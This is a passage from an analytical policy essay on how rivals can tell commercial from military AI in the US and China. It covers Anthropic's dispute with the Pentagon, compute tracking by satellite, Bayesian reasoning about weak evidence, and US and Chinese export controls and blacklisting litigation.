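Kot's indicators would also worry a Chinese analyst who applied them to the United States. According to scholarship Kot cites, the United States surpasses China in the scale and maturity of its security-technology sector, and its public and private institutions are more closely integrated in defence innovation. China's planners have treated the American system as both a threat and a model since the late 1990s. The American military began to absorb civilian expertise during the Second World War, when it recruited scientists from universities and industry, so the country has needed no named campaign like military-civil fusion. It does have offices that do similar work, such as the Defense Innovation Unit, which helps bring commercial technology into the armed forces. The Pentagon's latest budget request includes $956 million for the unit, according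 to MeriTalk, a government technology news site.

Kot doubts that a single scale could compare a system that developed over decades with one that a government is building according to a plan, and he does not say which country is more integrated.

American AI companies have moved closer to the military since 2025. Bego (2026), in *How a surge in defence and dual-use technology investment*, calls this "patriotic tech". She finds that Alphabet, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic are all pursuing contracts with the US Defense Department and allied ministries, and presenting their work as support for American aims. Some of these companies used to be wary of defence work. By one estimate, American and European defence start-ups also raised $7.7 billion in venture capital between January and October 2025, more than double the total for 2024. Bego expects these closer ties with the military to increase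 distrust between countries.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, worked closely with the Pentagon before their relationship broke down badly. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Seeks Court Rehearing In Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting* reports that the company signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. Within months the two were arguing over terms, because the Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose. The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* describes a later court filing in which Anthropic said it had agreed to drop all its restrictions except those against mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

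On February 27, 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk. Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation* (2026) notes that the government had previously used this label only for foreign adversaries. Contractors that wanted to keep working for the Pentagon could no longer do business with Anthropic.

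Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two laws. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled in August that the government had illegally punished the company for its public criticism. In September, a federal appeals court in Washington ruled two to one for the Pentagon in the other case. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the majority saw no reason to doubt the company's "noble intentions" but held that its motives did not matter. The majority found that the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic would design Claude to refuse work the military considered necessary. The Pentagon may therefore keep removing Claude and bar contractors from using it in defence work, but the rest of the federal government remains free to buy it.

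The legal dispute was still going on in November. The government asked the full appeals court not to rehear the case (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would rehear it, because it has reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

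### Can a rival rely on a firm's right to refuse?

Americans often say that the Chinese state can give its firms orders, while the Pentagon offers contracts that American firms can turn down.

The Anthropic dispute gives this view some support. Anthropic publicly refused the military and kept refusing though it risked losing a large contract and many of its customers, and a judge ruled that the government could not punish it for speaking out. The two sides seem very unlikely to have staged the dispute to reassure Beijing.

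A Chinese official could still find plenty to worry about in Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. Anthropic objected to only two uses of Claude, which left the Pentagon free to use it for many other military purposes. The armed forces also kept using Claude during the dispute. The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight* quotes a *Washington Post* report from March that Claude was "deeply embedded" in military systems and still supporting the bombing campaign in Iran.

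Days before the blacklisting, Hegseth also proposed using the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to provide its technology, according to MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal*. If one firm refuses to sell AI to a country's armed forces, they can still buy it from another that is willing. Judge Lin said that the Pentagon was free to choose any AI supplier.

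Chinese contract records look less like a system of orders than the American description suggests. McFaul and colleagues counted 3,789 organisations that bid for the AI contracts in their collection, more than the number of contracts. These bidders had commercial reasons to compete, since a public contract can lead to more profitable private ones, and registered military suppliers get subsidies and a better reputation. The state may also pressure firms in ways that leave no record, but it would not need to order a company to do work that thousands of organisations were already bidding for.

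Refusals are also much easier to see in the United States than in China. Anthropic's appeared in court filings and newspapers. If a Chinese company quietly decided not to bid, or talked an official out of a request, foreigners would probably never hear of it. Counting known refusals would therefore make the Chinese system look more uniform than it is.

War would probably weaken the distinction further. Kot recalls the London Declaration of 1909, which tried to settle which cargoes a navy could seize from merchant ships. It divided goods into those used only for war, those with both military and peaceful uses, and "free goods" that were unlikely to be used in war. These distinctions collapsed when the world wars began, because the warring states assumed that anything an enemy could import would free resources for its army. A right to refuse that courts uphold in peacetime might not last long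 in war.

A rival can therefore learn something from the difference between the two countries. Under American law, forcing an unwilling firm to help the government is slower and less certain to succeed. Anthropic's case had run for most of a year without a final answer, and a Chinese firm would have much less hope of resisting for so long. But most military AI work in either country seems to come from firms that want the business, so a rival can't use the legal right to refuse to judge how much of that work there is, which is what it most wants to know.

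### Private and military spending compared

The amount of private money involved makes these questions more serious. Tom's Hardware reported, from figures the *Financial Times* compiled after first-quarter results, that Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026. Not all of this is for AI. Capital spending covers everything a company buys to use for years, so the total includes offices and Amazon's warehouses as well as chips and data centres. Some of it also goes to sites outside the United States, such as the Amazon data centres in the Gulf that Iran attacked.

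No single number gives the Pentagon's AI budget. The broadest figure comes from the Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department. Its *DoW FY2027 Mandatory Funding Overview* requests $102.5 billion for fiscal year 2027 under "Next Generation Technology and Autonomy", a heading broad enough to cover more than AI. MeriTalk gives a narrower figure of $58.5 billion for AI and joint command and control, the systems that let the services share information and direct forces. Of this, $46 billion would pay for a "sovereign AI arsenal" over several years. Defence Blog's *Defense-wide budget reveals $4.2B request to build U.S. Military's own AI infrastructure* reports a single purchasing line of $4.2 billion for AI infrastructure, which had no funding in the previous two years.

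| | Amount | What it covers | How many times larger the four firms' plan is |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Four firms' capital spending, 2026** | $725 billion | All long-lived purchases, for AI or not | – |
| **Next Generation Technology and Autonomy, fiscal 2027** (Department of War) | $102.5 billion | A broad heading that is not limited to AI | about 7 |
| **AI and joint command and control, fiscal 2027** (MeriTalk) | $58.5 billion | Includes $46 billion for a multi-year project | about 12 |
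| **Sovereign AI infrastructure, fiscal 2027** (Defence Blog) | $4.2 billion | One purchasing line | about 170 |

The three Pentagon figures may overlap, so they should not be added together. They are also requests. The Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress, says the Pentagon's plan assumes lawmakers will pass a separate bill to provide the mandatory part of the money. The $102.5 billion and the $4.2 billion depend entirely on that bill. The private and military totals may also overlap, since the Pentagon may spend some of its money renting computers from the same four companies.

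Even with those caveats, the four firms' planned spending is far larger than the $58.5 billion request. If only 8% of that spending went to capacity for the armed forces, it would match the whole request, and nobody could identify a share that small by looking at the buildings.

The known Chinese figures show an even wider gap between commercial and military spending. McFaul and colleagues collected AI contracts from 2023 and 2024, and the 2,090 that listed a price totalled $535.5 million. Huawei's Horinger data centre alone cost about twelve times as much. Including the missing and classified contracts would narrow that gap, perhaps by a lot. CSET's earlier study estimated that the Chinese military was probably spending more than $1.6 billion a year on AI in 2020. At that rate, the military would have needed four years to spend what Horinger cost.

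## What can a rival learn from the AI investment it sees?

Spending is the easiest thing to follow, at least in the United States, where technology companies publish their accounts every quarter. In June 2026 Epoch AI projected that capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter. It also calculated that investment in AI data centres, hardware and networking had reached 1.4% of US GDP, up from 0.7%. But the capital spending figures don't separate servers rented to an army from those rented to a supermarket.

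Chips are harder to count. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. It could assign another 1.1 million only to China as a whole, and about 3.4 million to a mix of smaller firms and unknown owners. The Chinese total is rough because Epoch AI works out Nvidia's sales there from reported revenue and does not explicitly model smuggling.

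### From cooling fans to computing power

A large data centre is hard to hide because it has to get rid of so much heat. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes how the group's analysts estimate computing power from a photograph. They tell an AI data centre from a warehouse or factory by its cooling units, rows of backup generators and electrical substation. They then count the cooling units, measure the fans, and use data on hundreds of commercial cooling products to estimate how much heat the equipment can remove. Nearly all the electricity a data centre uses becomes heat, so they can work out the power available for computers from the cooling capacity. They divide that power by what each chip needs, with an allowance for the rest of the server, to get the number of chips. They often have to infer the type of chip from what the owner had been buying.

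At a Google site in Omaha, analysts estimated 210.5 megawatts of cooling from seven cooling towers, almost exactly the figure in a permit. But at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, they mistook one kind of cooling equipment for another and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that size.

The published cost of Huawei's Horinger data centre, $6.4 billion, also appears to come from this chain of estimates. Epoch AI assumes that a gigawatt of computing power costs about $38 billion to build, whatever the hardware. At that rate, Horinger's 170 megawatts would cost about $6.5 billion. A rival that took the high cost as confirmation of the site's size would count the same evidence twice.

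Satellite images are useful for checking companies' claims. In April 2025 Khazna, a data-centre builder in the United Arab Emirates, announced that the steel structures of its new site at Ajman were complete. *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, a report from the Federation of American Scientists, compares this claim with an image taken less than three weeks earlier that shows unfinished foundations. The steel seemed to be nearing completion only around August. Satellite images are less useful once a site is running, because a finished building changes little from above.

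Satellites reliably detect only sites above about 10 megawatts, enough to power roughly 10,000 H100 chips, according to Koopmanschap and Barten. Epoch AI estimated that, as of early December 2026, its database covered 46% of the world's AI computing power, but the true share could be between 30% and 79%.

Some military work needs far fewer chips than that. Chang Guang Satellite Technology runs China's largest commercial network of Earth-observation satellites. According to BusinessToday's *From Silicon Valley to orbit*, relaying CNBC's reporting, the company's scientists used 16 Nvidia chips to train a model that identifies aircraft, warships and military installations in satellite pictures. Iran bought one of the network's satellites in 2024 and used it to monitor American bases, though it is unclear whether anyone used this model on pictures from Iran's strikes in March 2026. An analyst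 counting cooling fans would not have noticed 16 chips, but outsiders could learn about the model because the scientists had described it in a paper.

### Whose work are the machines doing?

Outsiders can learn something about the kind of work done at Huawei's Horinger data center but very little about its customers. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, cite Huawei documents that describe servers intended mainly for training and running large models. They think the campus "likely serves a diverse set of end users and applications", which could be true with or without military customers.

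A rival that knows who owns the chips may still not know who uses them, because most leading AI developers rent theirs. Epoch AI warns that its ownership data do not track usage. Contracts between developers and cloud companies are often secret, so its analysts may not know how much of a site each customer has.

Researchers have made some progress in tracking how AI developers use computing power. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* covers estimates of how much the leading developers use for research, training models and inference (running finished models). A rival could use these figures to judge how fast a company might improve its models, but they would not show whether the people using the models were soldiers.

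Someone inside the building could learn more. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe around the power cables of a single Nvidia H200 chip and made 930 five-second recordings of the current, covering 17 AI models and 25 other kinds of activity. Their program distinguished training, inference and non-AI computing with 97% accuracy, even for models that were new to it. Training is recognisable because the chip repeatedly stops to update the model's weights, which it never does during inference.

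The tests covered only one chip, so it is unclear how well the method works on others. Even a perfect version would reveal the type of computation but not its purpose. Teaching a model to find tumours in X-rays and teaching one to find missile launchers in drone footage would both show up as training. A foreign government would also need physical access to the chip to use the method.

The results of the work are also hidden. Two laboratories with identical chips can produce models of very different quality because they have different data and methods. A rival that has measured a data centre correctly knows roughly how much computing its owner can do, but not how good the owner's models are.

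### How much should a large data centre change a rival's mind?

Evidence should strengthen an observer's belief only if it is more likely when the belief is true than when it is false. If a country would build a large cluster of AI chips for commercial reasons anyway, seeing one reveals little about whether the country also has a military use for it.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose a government thinks there is a 20% chance that its rival has a major military AI programme. A rival with such a programme would build a large cluster 95% of the time. A rival without one would build it 90% of the time, because its companies want the computing power.

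Among 1,000 rivals like this, 200 would have a military programme, and 190 of those would build the cluster. Of the 800 without a military programme, 720 would build it. So 190 of the 910 clusters, or about 21%, would belong to countries with a military programme. After seeing the cluster, the government should raise its estimate of the chance that the rival has a military programme from 20% to about 21%. Soviet analysts who worried about the Space Shuttle were in a similar position, since the Americans might well have built it with or without military plans.

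A government can learn more from seeing missile silos than from seeing AI investment. Suppose that 90% of rivals with a major missile programme dig silos, and that only 5% of the others dig something that looks like one. If the government again starts with a belief of 20% that its rival has a programme, then out of 1,000 such rivals, 180 with a programme and 40 without one would appear to be digging silos. Seeing a silo should therefore raise its belief to about 82%.

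| What the observer finds | How likely with a programme | How likely without one | Belief afterwards (from 20%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A large AI cluster** | 95% | 90% | about 21% |
| **No AI cluster** | 5% | 10% | about 11% |
| **Missile silos** | 90% | 5% | about 82% |
| **No missile silos** | 10% | 95% | about 3% |

The observer gets the new odds by multiplying the original odds (1 to 4) by the ratio between the two likelihoods. That ratio is 95 to 90, or about 1.06, for the cluster and 90 to 5, or 18, for the silos. If commercial cover were perfect, the ratio would be exactly 1, and the observer would learn nothing about the rival's purpose, however good the pictures were.

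The ratio depends on the country as well as the technology. If a rival had few companies that could use so much computing power, it might build the cluster for commercial reasons only 30% of the time. Seeing the cluster would then raise the government's belief to about 44%. The same reasoning applies to Jervis's railways, where a line with no freight to carry was more alarming than a busy one.

### Can a state reassure its rival by holding back?

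A peaceful state might decide not to build the cluster, hoping to show that it has no military programme. In the example, this would lower its rival's estimate of the chance that it is arming from 20% to about 11%. Building the cluster changes the estimate less, because nearly every state builds one. But the state that holds back would give up a large commercial investment, and the growth it might have brought, without removing the suspicion. A state that doesn't dig missile silos gives up nothing its economy needs and lowers the same estimate to about 3%.

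The 11% also depends on the rival being sure that there is no cluster. If it could find only half of all such clusters, failing to see one would lower its belief only to about 19%. It would be much more likely to find a cluster the size of Horinger, but a state could spread the same number of chips across many ordinary buildings. A state arming in secret would also have reason to hide its clusters.

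### When should the observer react?

The government must also decide whether to react, for example by arming, or do nothing. Suppose it loses 9 if it does nothing and the programme is real, and wastes 1 if it reacts and there is no programme. Reacting is the better choice when 9 times the probability of a programme is greater than the probability of no programme, which is true whenever the government believes a programme is more than 10% likely.

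The government therefore reacts whether or not it sees the cluster, because its belief is about 21% if it does and still about 11% if it doesn't. By holding back, the rival has given up a valuable investment without changing what the government does.

The cluster is weak evidence whenever the two likelihoods are close together, whatever the other numbers are. The finding that restraint fails is much less robust, because the government's belief after seeing no cluster, 11%, is only just above the threshold. If missing a programme were seven times as bad as a false alarm, instead of nine, the threshold would be 12.5% and the government would leave alone a rival that built no cluster. It would do the same if it had started with a belief of 15%. Restraint can work, but only if the observer is not very afraid of missing a programme and not already confident that one exists.

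The example also simplifies by treating a military programme as something a rival either has or lacks. China's published contracts and the Pentagon's budget requests leave no doubt that both countries' armed forces buy AI. It remains unclear how large each programme is and how much of a given site serves it. A government might also react in small steps, such as collecting more intelligence, before it buys any weapons.

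A large cluster also adds to a rival's latent capability. If that made missing a programme 19 times as harmful as a false alarm, the threshold for reacting would fall from 10% to 5%. The government might then react to a site even though seeing it had barely changed the government's view of what the rival was doing.

Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2023), in *Mistrust, Misperception, and Misunderstanding*, analyse a game with a similar threshold. Each of two states chooses a peaceful or a hostile action, and either might be a "bad" type that is always hostile. A normal state gets 1 if both are peaceful and 0 if both are hostile. It gets *g*, which is less than 1, if it is hostile to a peaceful rival, and loses *l* if it is peaceful towards a hostile one. So a false alarm costs it 1 − *g* and a missed threat costs it *l*. Even if it expects every normal rival to be peaceful, it does better to be hostile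 when the probability of facing a bad type is above

(1 − *g*) / (1 − *g* + *l*).

If *l* is nine times as large as 1 − *g*, this threshold is 10%, as in the example.

The game also includes the spiral Jervis described, since a state that expects its rival to be hostile chooses to be hostile too. A false alarm can therefore do much more harm than leading a state to build some weapons it doesn't need.

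A further problem, which Acemoglu and Wolitzky call "misunderstanding", arises when a state does not know what its rival has observed or how much its rival trusts it. A government may see its companies' new data centre as ordinary business. If a neighbour starts arming in response, the government may see the arming as unprovoked.

### Iraq and Biopreparat

American intelligence on Iraq before the 2003 invasion is a well-known false alarm. In 2001 Iraq tried to buy tens of thousands of high-strength aluminium tubes. CIA analysts thought they were for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. Specialists at the US Energy Department thought they were more likely for artillery rockets, which Iraq had made from similar tubes before. The main US intelligence estimate, in October 2002, adopted the CIA's view and cited the tubes as evidence that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme. American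 officials also worried about civilian chemical plants, including some at Fallujah that made chlorine and phenol, because Iraq could have used them to make weapons.

After the invasion, the American-led Iraq Survey Group searched the country. It found no revived nuclear programme and no credible sign that Iraq had resumed making chemical weapons after 1991.

The tubes were weak evidence for the same reason as the cluster. An army that wanted rockets would have bought them whether or not the country had a nuclear programme. The parallel with a data centre is imperfect, since both likely uses of the tubes were military. Much of the suspicion came from Iraq's record of concealing a nuclear programme before 1991 and then obstructing UN inspectors for years. False testimony added to the suspicion, particularly from an Iraqi defector codenamed Curveball, who made up a story about mobile biological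 weapons laboratories.

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, American officials also thought it would be very dangerous to miss a real programme. Condoleezza Rice, the national security adviser, warned in September 2002 that the proof might come as a mushroom cloud. When officials already think a programme is likely and set a low threshold for acting, they need very little new evidence to act. But a low threshold makes sense only if a false alarm does little harm, and in this case the false alarm led to a war.

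Foreign governments made the opposite mistake about the Soviet organisation Biopreparat. Soon after signing the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons, the Soviet Union set up Biopreparat as a civilian body for biotechnology research and production. It employed tens of thousands of people and made real vaccines and medicines. Its institutes and factories also developed anthrax, plague and smallpox as weapons.

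This was very effective cover, because a country with a large pharmaceutical industry needs microbiologists, secure laboratories and big fermentation tanks anyway. Western governments suspected that the Soviets had biological weapons, especially after an anthrax outbreak killed dozens of people near a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk in 1979. Such an outbreak was much more likely if the laboratory was working on weapons, but Western governments could learn little from it about the supposedly civilian institutes elsewhere.

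Those governments did not learn how large Biopreparat's weapons work was until Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of its institutes, defected to Britain in 1989. When American and British teams visited several Biopreparat sites in 1991, their hosts still denied that the work was for weapons. In 1992, almost two decades after Biopreparat was founded, its former deputy head, Ken Alibek, moved to the United States and confirmed much of what Pasechnik had said.

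## How have governments acted when they could not tell?

For more than thirty years, American officials have had doubts about Chinese technology much like those about Biopreparat. They have still had to decide whether American firms could sell China computers and chips that its army could also use. Kot traces how they handled those sales. For most of that time they relied on end-user control, which allows sales to civilian buyers and refuses military ones. In October 2022 they replaced it, for the most advanced chips, with a country-wide control, which applies whoever the buyer is.

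The United States had used a country-wide control before. It embargoed China during the Korean War and still sold it almost nothing in 1971. Officials then assumed that anything China gained from trade, even in civilian goods, would eventually strengthen its army.

### Checking the buyer

The United States banned arms sales to China after the Chinese army crushed protests in June 1989, but American firms went on selling it dual-use technology. The United States could not have stopped that trade alone. The Western allies had coordinated their export controls through COCOM, which they dissolved in 1994. Its replacement, the Wassenaar Arrangement, is voluntary and has no agreed target countries. European governments saw China mainly as a market, so if an American firm turned down a Chinese order, a European one could fill it.

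The "Run Faster" coalition of American officials argued that losing orders from Chinese buyers would harm national security as well as business, because the US military increasingly depended on commercial technology firms. This argument held only if the exports did not directly help the Chinese army, so officials needed a way to tell military buyers from civilian ones.

The 1996 rules for powerful computers set different performance limits for civilian and military buyers, measured in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). A civilian buyer in China could import a computer of up to 7,000 MTOPS without a licence, while the limit for a military buyer was 2,000. A 5,000-MTOPS machine could therefore go to a weather bureau without a licence but not to a missile laboratory, although it would have run equally well in either.

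The Commerce Department kept the same principle in its "China Rule" of 2007. Its policy was to approve exports for civilian use and generally to refuse those that would make a "direct and significant contribution" to China's military capabilities. For 20 categories of sensitive products, a seller needed a licence if it knew or had reason to suspect that the buyer intended a military use. The department also let trusted civilian buyers, called Validated End-Users, receive some goods without a licence. Kot cites an estimate that the United States exported $22.6 billion of dual-use technology subject to export controls to China in 2020, 97.9% of it without a licence.

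This system works only if someone can find out who the buyer is and what they will do with the goods. In the 1990s Chinese defence conglomerates reorganised themselves into corporations and posed as civilian businesses to buy foreign technology. One former senior Pentagon official recalled a "strong feeling" in the mid-1990s that the ban on arms sales would make buying dual-use technology more attractive to China.

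Even good checks let some buyers through. As a made-up example, suppose 50 Chinese buyers plan to pass AI chips to the army and checks catch each of them 90% of the time. About five would succeed, and the chance of catching all 50 would be about 1 in 200. Five small shipments could easily supply the 16 chips that Chang Guang's scientists used to train their model for spotting warships, but not the many thousands needed to train a leading general-purpose model.

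### The Entity List

When American officials conclude that a buyer is helping the Chinese military, they can put it on the Entity List, a Commerce Department list of organisations to which American firms may not freely send controlled technology. The department created the list in 1997 to keep goods away from programmes for weapons of mass destruction, and later widened it to cover other threats to national security, including support for China's military modernisation.

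Kot counted 132 Chinese entries listed for military end use in May 2019 and 712 in March 2025. These 580 additions made up about two-thirds of the new entries Kot counted across four main reasons for listing, which were military end use, diversion of goods to Russia, diversion elsewhere, and human rights abuses.

To get these figures, Kot downloaded the list and used a program to collect the government's published justification for each entry. A language model, GPT-3.5-turbo, then sorted the justifications into categories and gave each answer a confidence score. Kot repeated the sorting with a slightly different prompt and personally reviewed the entries where the two runs disagreed or the model reported low confidence. This check is sensible but would miss an entry that the model confidently put in the same wrong category twice. Kot also used the 2025 version of the list, so the 2019 figure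 may omit organisations that the government had removed by then.

A few sorting errors cannot explain growth this large. But the growth measures American suspicion, and it does not show that five times as many Chinese organisations were helping the army. The US government may have looked harder, or started listing subsidiaries it had previously ignored.

The sharp rise began when the first Trump administration added Huawei in May 2019. Its main official reason was that Huawei had violated US sanctions on Iran, although American politicians had worried for years about the company's ties to the Chinese state. Kot thinks the administration also wanted to pressure China in trade talks.

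### From suspect buyers to a suspect country

On October 7, 2022, the U.S. Commerce Department began requiring a licence to send advanced computing chips, and the equipment for making them, to anyone in China. Earlier controls had covered chips designed or modified for military use. The new ones also covered ordinary commercial chips, because these could help China develop weapons. The department said the Chinese military had used supercomputers to improve the design and testing of nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles.

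The export control specialists Martijn Rasser and Kevin Wolf, whom Kot quotes, read the rule as a judgement that China's ability to make advanced chips and supercomputers was itself a danger, "regardless of any particular application, end user, or end use". An official applying such a rule needs to know only where the chip is going and how powerful it is, which are both much easier to check than whether a Chinese cloud company has military customers.

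A complete ban on chip sales harms civilian buyers. If only 50 of 1,000 Chinese customers would have passed chips to the army, the ban also refuses the other 950. It does not stop every military purchase either, since people can smuggle chips. A government would choose a complete ban only if it thought that letting a military buyer through did far more harm than refusing a civilian one, or if it did not mind harming civilian buyers.

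In January 2025 the Biden administration went further with a framework for chip exports that sorted every country into three tiers. Countries in the middle tier had to guard against chips being diverted to China before they could import large numbers of them. The Trump administration withdrew the framework that May.

### The Pentagon's list of "Chinese military companies"

As the Commerce Department moved away from judging individual buyers, Congress asked the Pentagon to judge more of them. Section 1260H of the 2021 defence act requires the Pentagon to publish an annual list of "Chinese military companies" operating in the United States. Under the legal test set out in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *WuXi AppTec Co., Ltd. v. U.S. Department of Defense* (2026), a company must do commercial business and meet one of two other conditions.

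One condition is that the company is tied to the Chinese military, the security services or certain government bodies, including the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology and SASAC, the commission that supervises China's state-owned companies. The company can be owned or controlled by one of these bodies, or act as its agent. In December 2024 Congress added being "affiliated with" one of them, which it defined as being "in close formal or informal association". The other condition is that the company is a "military-civil fusion contributor" to China's defence industry.

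Neither condition requires the Pentagon to show that the Chinese army uses the company's products. The Federal Register's *Notice of Availability of Designation of Chinese Military Companies* (2026) mostly cites ties to the state as reasons for the latest listings. The Pentagon listed Alibaba because it is "indirectly affiliated" with SASAC and affiliated with the industry ministry, and gave the same reasons for Baidu. It listed the carmaker BYD partly for being located in, or affiliated with, a military-civil fusion enterprise zone. It listed China Three Gorges Corporation, which runs the Three Gorges Dam, only because SASAC owns and controls it.

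These resemble Kot's indicators of a suspect company and have the same limitation. A large Chinese company would struggle to avoid some association with a ministry or a state-owned firm, even if it sold nothing to the army. The Pentagon may have better evidence in classified files, but outsiders cannot judge that.

The list grew from 134 companies in 2025 to 188 in June 2026. The Takshashila Institution's *An Updated 1260H List* (2026) puts the net increase at 54, after the Pentagon removed 10 firms. According to WilmerHale's *Pentagon Adds 65 New Entities to the 1260H List* (2026), the additions include makers of batteries, solar panels, display screens and robots, as well as technology companies.

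A version of the new list had appeared on the Federal Register's website four months earlier, on February 13, 2026, but the Pentagon had it taken down about an hour later without an official explanation. DLA Piper (2026) found the June version almost identical. The one notable difference was that it kept two memory chip makers, YMTC and CXMT, which the February version had removed.

Being on the list used to do little more than damage a company's reputation. Since June 30, 2026, the Pentagon has been unable to sign or renew contracts with listed companies, and from 2027 it may not buy their products through third parties. Alibaba says it has no military ties and that its products are for retail, logistics and business technology. When news of its likely listing emerged in November 2025, it also said it did no business with the US military and so would carry on as usual, according to wallstreet-online's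 *Pentagon stuft BYD, Alibaba & Baidu als militärnah ein*.

The listing was much more serious for WuXi AppTec, a Chinese company that develops and makes medicines for other firms. About 70% of its 2025 revenue came from American customers, and some of them cancelled contracts within weeks. The Pentagon bears little of that cost, so it has less reason than WuXi or its customers to worry about listing a company by mistake.

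### What the courts have found

Lawsuits are one of the few ways outsiders can see the evidence behind these suspicions. WuXi did not learn why the Pentagon had listed it until it sued. An internal Pentagon report gave three grounds. AVIC, a state-owned aircraft maker, held 5.32% of WuXi through an investment fund. WuXi had allegedly taken part in research with universities that a Chinese defence agency supervises. A WuXi subsidiary had worked on one study with the Chinese military's main hospital.

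To win a temporary order against the listing, WuXi had to show that all three of the Pentagon's grounds would probably fail, because each was supposed to be enough by itself. On August 7, 2026, the judge ruled that it had. American courts are extremely deferential to the government on national security, and the government needed only evidence that a reasonable person might accept as adequate. The ruling was preliminary, but losing under such a lenient standard suggests that the Pentagon's case was weak.

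In November the Pentagon took WuXi off the list. In *WuXi AppTec removed from US military company list after court order*, the Chinese state newspaper Global Times celebrated the removal as a victory over an "overstretched" idea of national security. It also quoted the Pentagon's notice that the removal is "without prejudice to relisting" WuXi on other grounds.

Hesai makes lidar, laser sensors that help cars detect their surroundings. In October 2024 the Pentagon withdrew its original listing of Hesai and immediately listed the company again, according to the federal appeals court opinion in *Hesai Technology Co., Ltd. v. United States Department of Defense* (Garcia, 2026). Kot's statement that the Pentagon removed Hesai from the list without a court ruling is therefore misleading. In August 2026 the court ruled that the Pentagon should first have shown Hesai its unclassified evidence and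 let the company respond.

The Pentagon had argued that companies warned in advance might hide their ties to foreign governments, for example by moving assets into new firms or concealing who owned them. That worry is reasonable for a government that identifies military companies by their ownership. But the court found that the Pentagon had not explained how Hesai, which was publicly traded and already knew it was under suspicion, would do this.

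The Pentagon's main evidence against the drone maker DJI was classified. Its report had a section headed "DJI Contributes to the Chinese Defense Industrial Base", but the public version blacked out everything under the heading. Tom's Hardware's *DJI scores a win in fight against US ban* reports that the first judge upheld the finding without reading the classified text. The appeals court told him to look again, but it accepted that DJI had knowingly received government assistance through an official status that brings subsidies and tax breaks.

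Xiaomi, which makes smartphones, was on an earlier version of the list. A federal judge blocked that listing in March 2021, and the Pentagon agreed to drop it two months later. Kot writes, incorrectly, that Xiaomi left the list without a court ruling. The Pentagon had relied on Xiaomi's investment in 5G and AI and on an award that the Chinese government had given its founder. A smartphone maker would invest in both technologies for commercial reasons, so the investment was very weak evidence of military ties.

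| Company | What the court decided | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| **Xiaomi** (phones) | Blocked the listing, March 2021 | Off the list |
| **WuXi AppTec** (medicines) | Blocked the listing, August 2026 | Off the list since November 2026 |
| **DJI** (drones) | Ordered a fresh look at the classified evidence, August 2026 | Still listed |
| **Hesai** (car sensors) | Found the procedure unfair, August 2026 | Still listed |
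| **Alibaba** (online retail, cloud computing, AI) | Blocked a rule against sharing lobbyists with Pentagon contractors, October 2026 | Still listed |

None of these rulings establishes that a company is free of military ties. Fakti.bg's *Alibaba wins legal battle against Pentagon* (2026) notes that the court has not yet decided whether Alibaba belongs on the list, because it wants to examine the Pentagon's evidence first. Mathur-Ashton's *Gene Firm Sues Pentagon Over 'Chinese Military' Label* (2026) reports that a gene-sequencing company also sued on similar grounds in November.

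The rulings show how hard it is to apply a test company by company. American officials have spies, satellites and years of experience studying Chinese industry, yet they failed to give a judge adequate public evidence against WuXi. This helps explain why they like country-wide rules, which don't require the government to prove anything about a particular buyer.

### China's own controls

China's government has the same problem with the materials China exports. Gallium, for example, is used in both military radar and phone chargers. In December 2024, a day after Washington tightened its chip controls, China's commerce ministry banned exports of dual-use goods to the US military or for military purposes. The same announcement added a country-wide control to this end-user control, saying that China would generally refuse to allow exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States.

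The ministry keeps an export control list too. In January 2025 it added 28 American organisations, including the weapons maker Lockheed Martin, which is easy to identify as a military company. China's rules also provide for a watch list of foreign buyers whose use of Chinese goods officials have been unable to verify. By providing for this list, China openly admits that its officials cannot always tell commercial from military use.

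In October 2025 China announced export controls on rare earths, metals that electronics and weapons makers both need. It said it would refuse exports to foreign military users and decide case by case on exports for advanced chips or for AI with potential military uses. It suspended these rules for a year after a trade truce with Washington.

China went furthest with Japan. In January 2026, during a quarrel over Taiwan, it banned dual-use exports to Japanese military users and for any other use that would help strengthen Japan's military. The second part of the ban might cover almost any advanced factory, so Chinese officials could use it to restrict dual-use exports to the whole country.

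China's measures often came soon after an American restriction or a political dispute, so it is hard to know whether Chinese officials were worried about who would use their gallium or simply wanted to retaliate. In November 2025 they suspended the general refusal to sell gallium to the United States but kept the ban on military buyers. This suggests they valued the general refusal at least partly as something to trade away.

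### Did the doubt cause these policies?

Kot argues that the United States tightened its controls because it found Chinese companies harder to tell apart from the state and the army. The timing fits this argument, since Washington used end-user control while China seemed to be privatising and stopped relying on it for advanced chips after Xi made military-civil fusion a national strategy. The Commerce Department referred to that strategy when it updated the chip controls in October 2023.

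Other things also changed over the same period, including the state of relations and whether China could buy the technology from someone else. The table shows these two alongside Kot's account.

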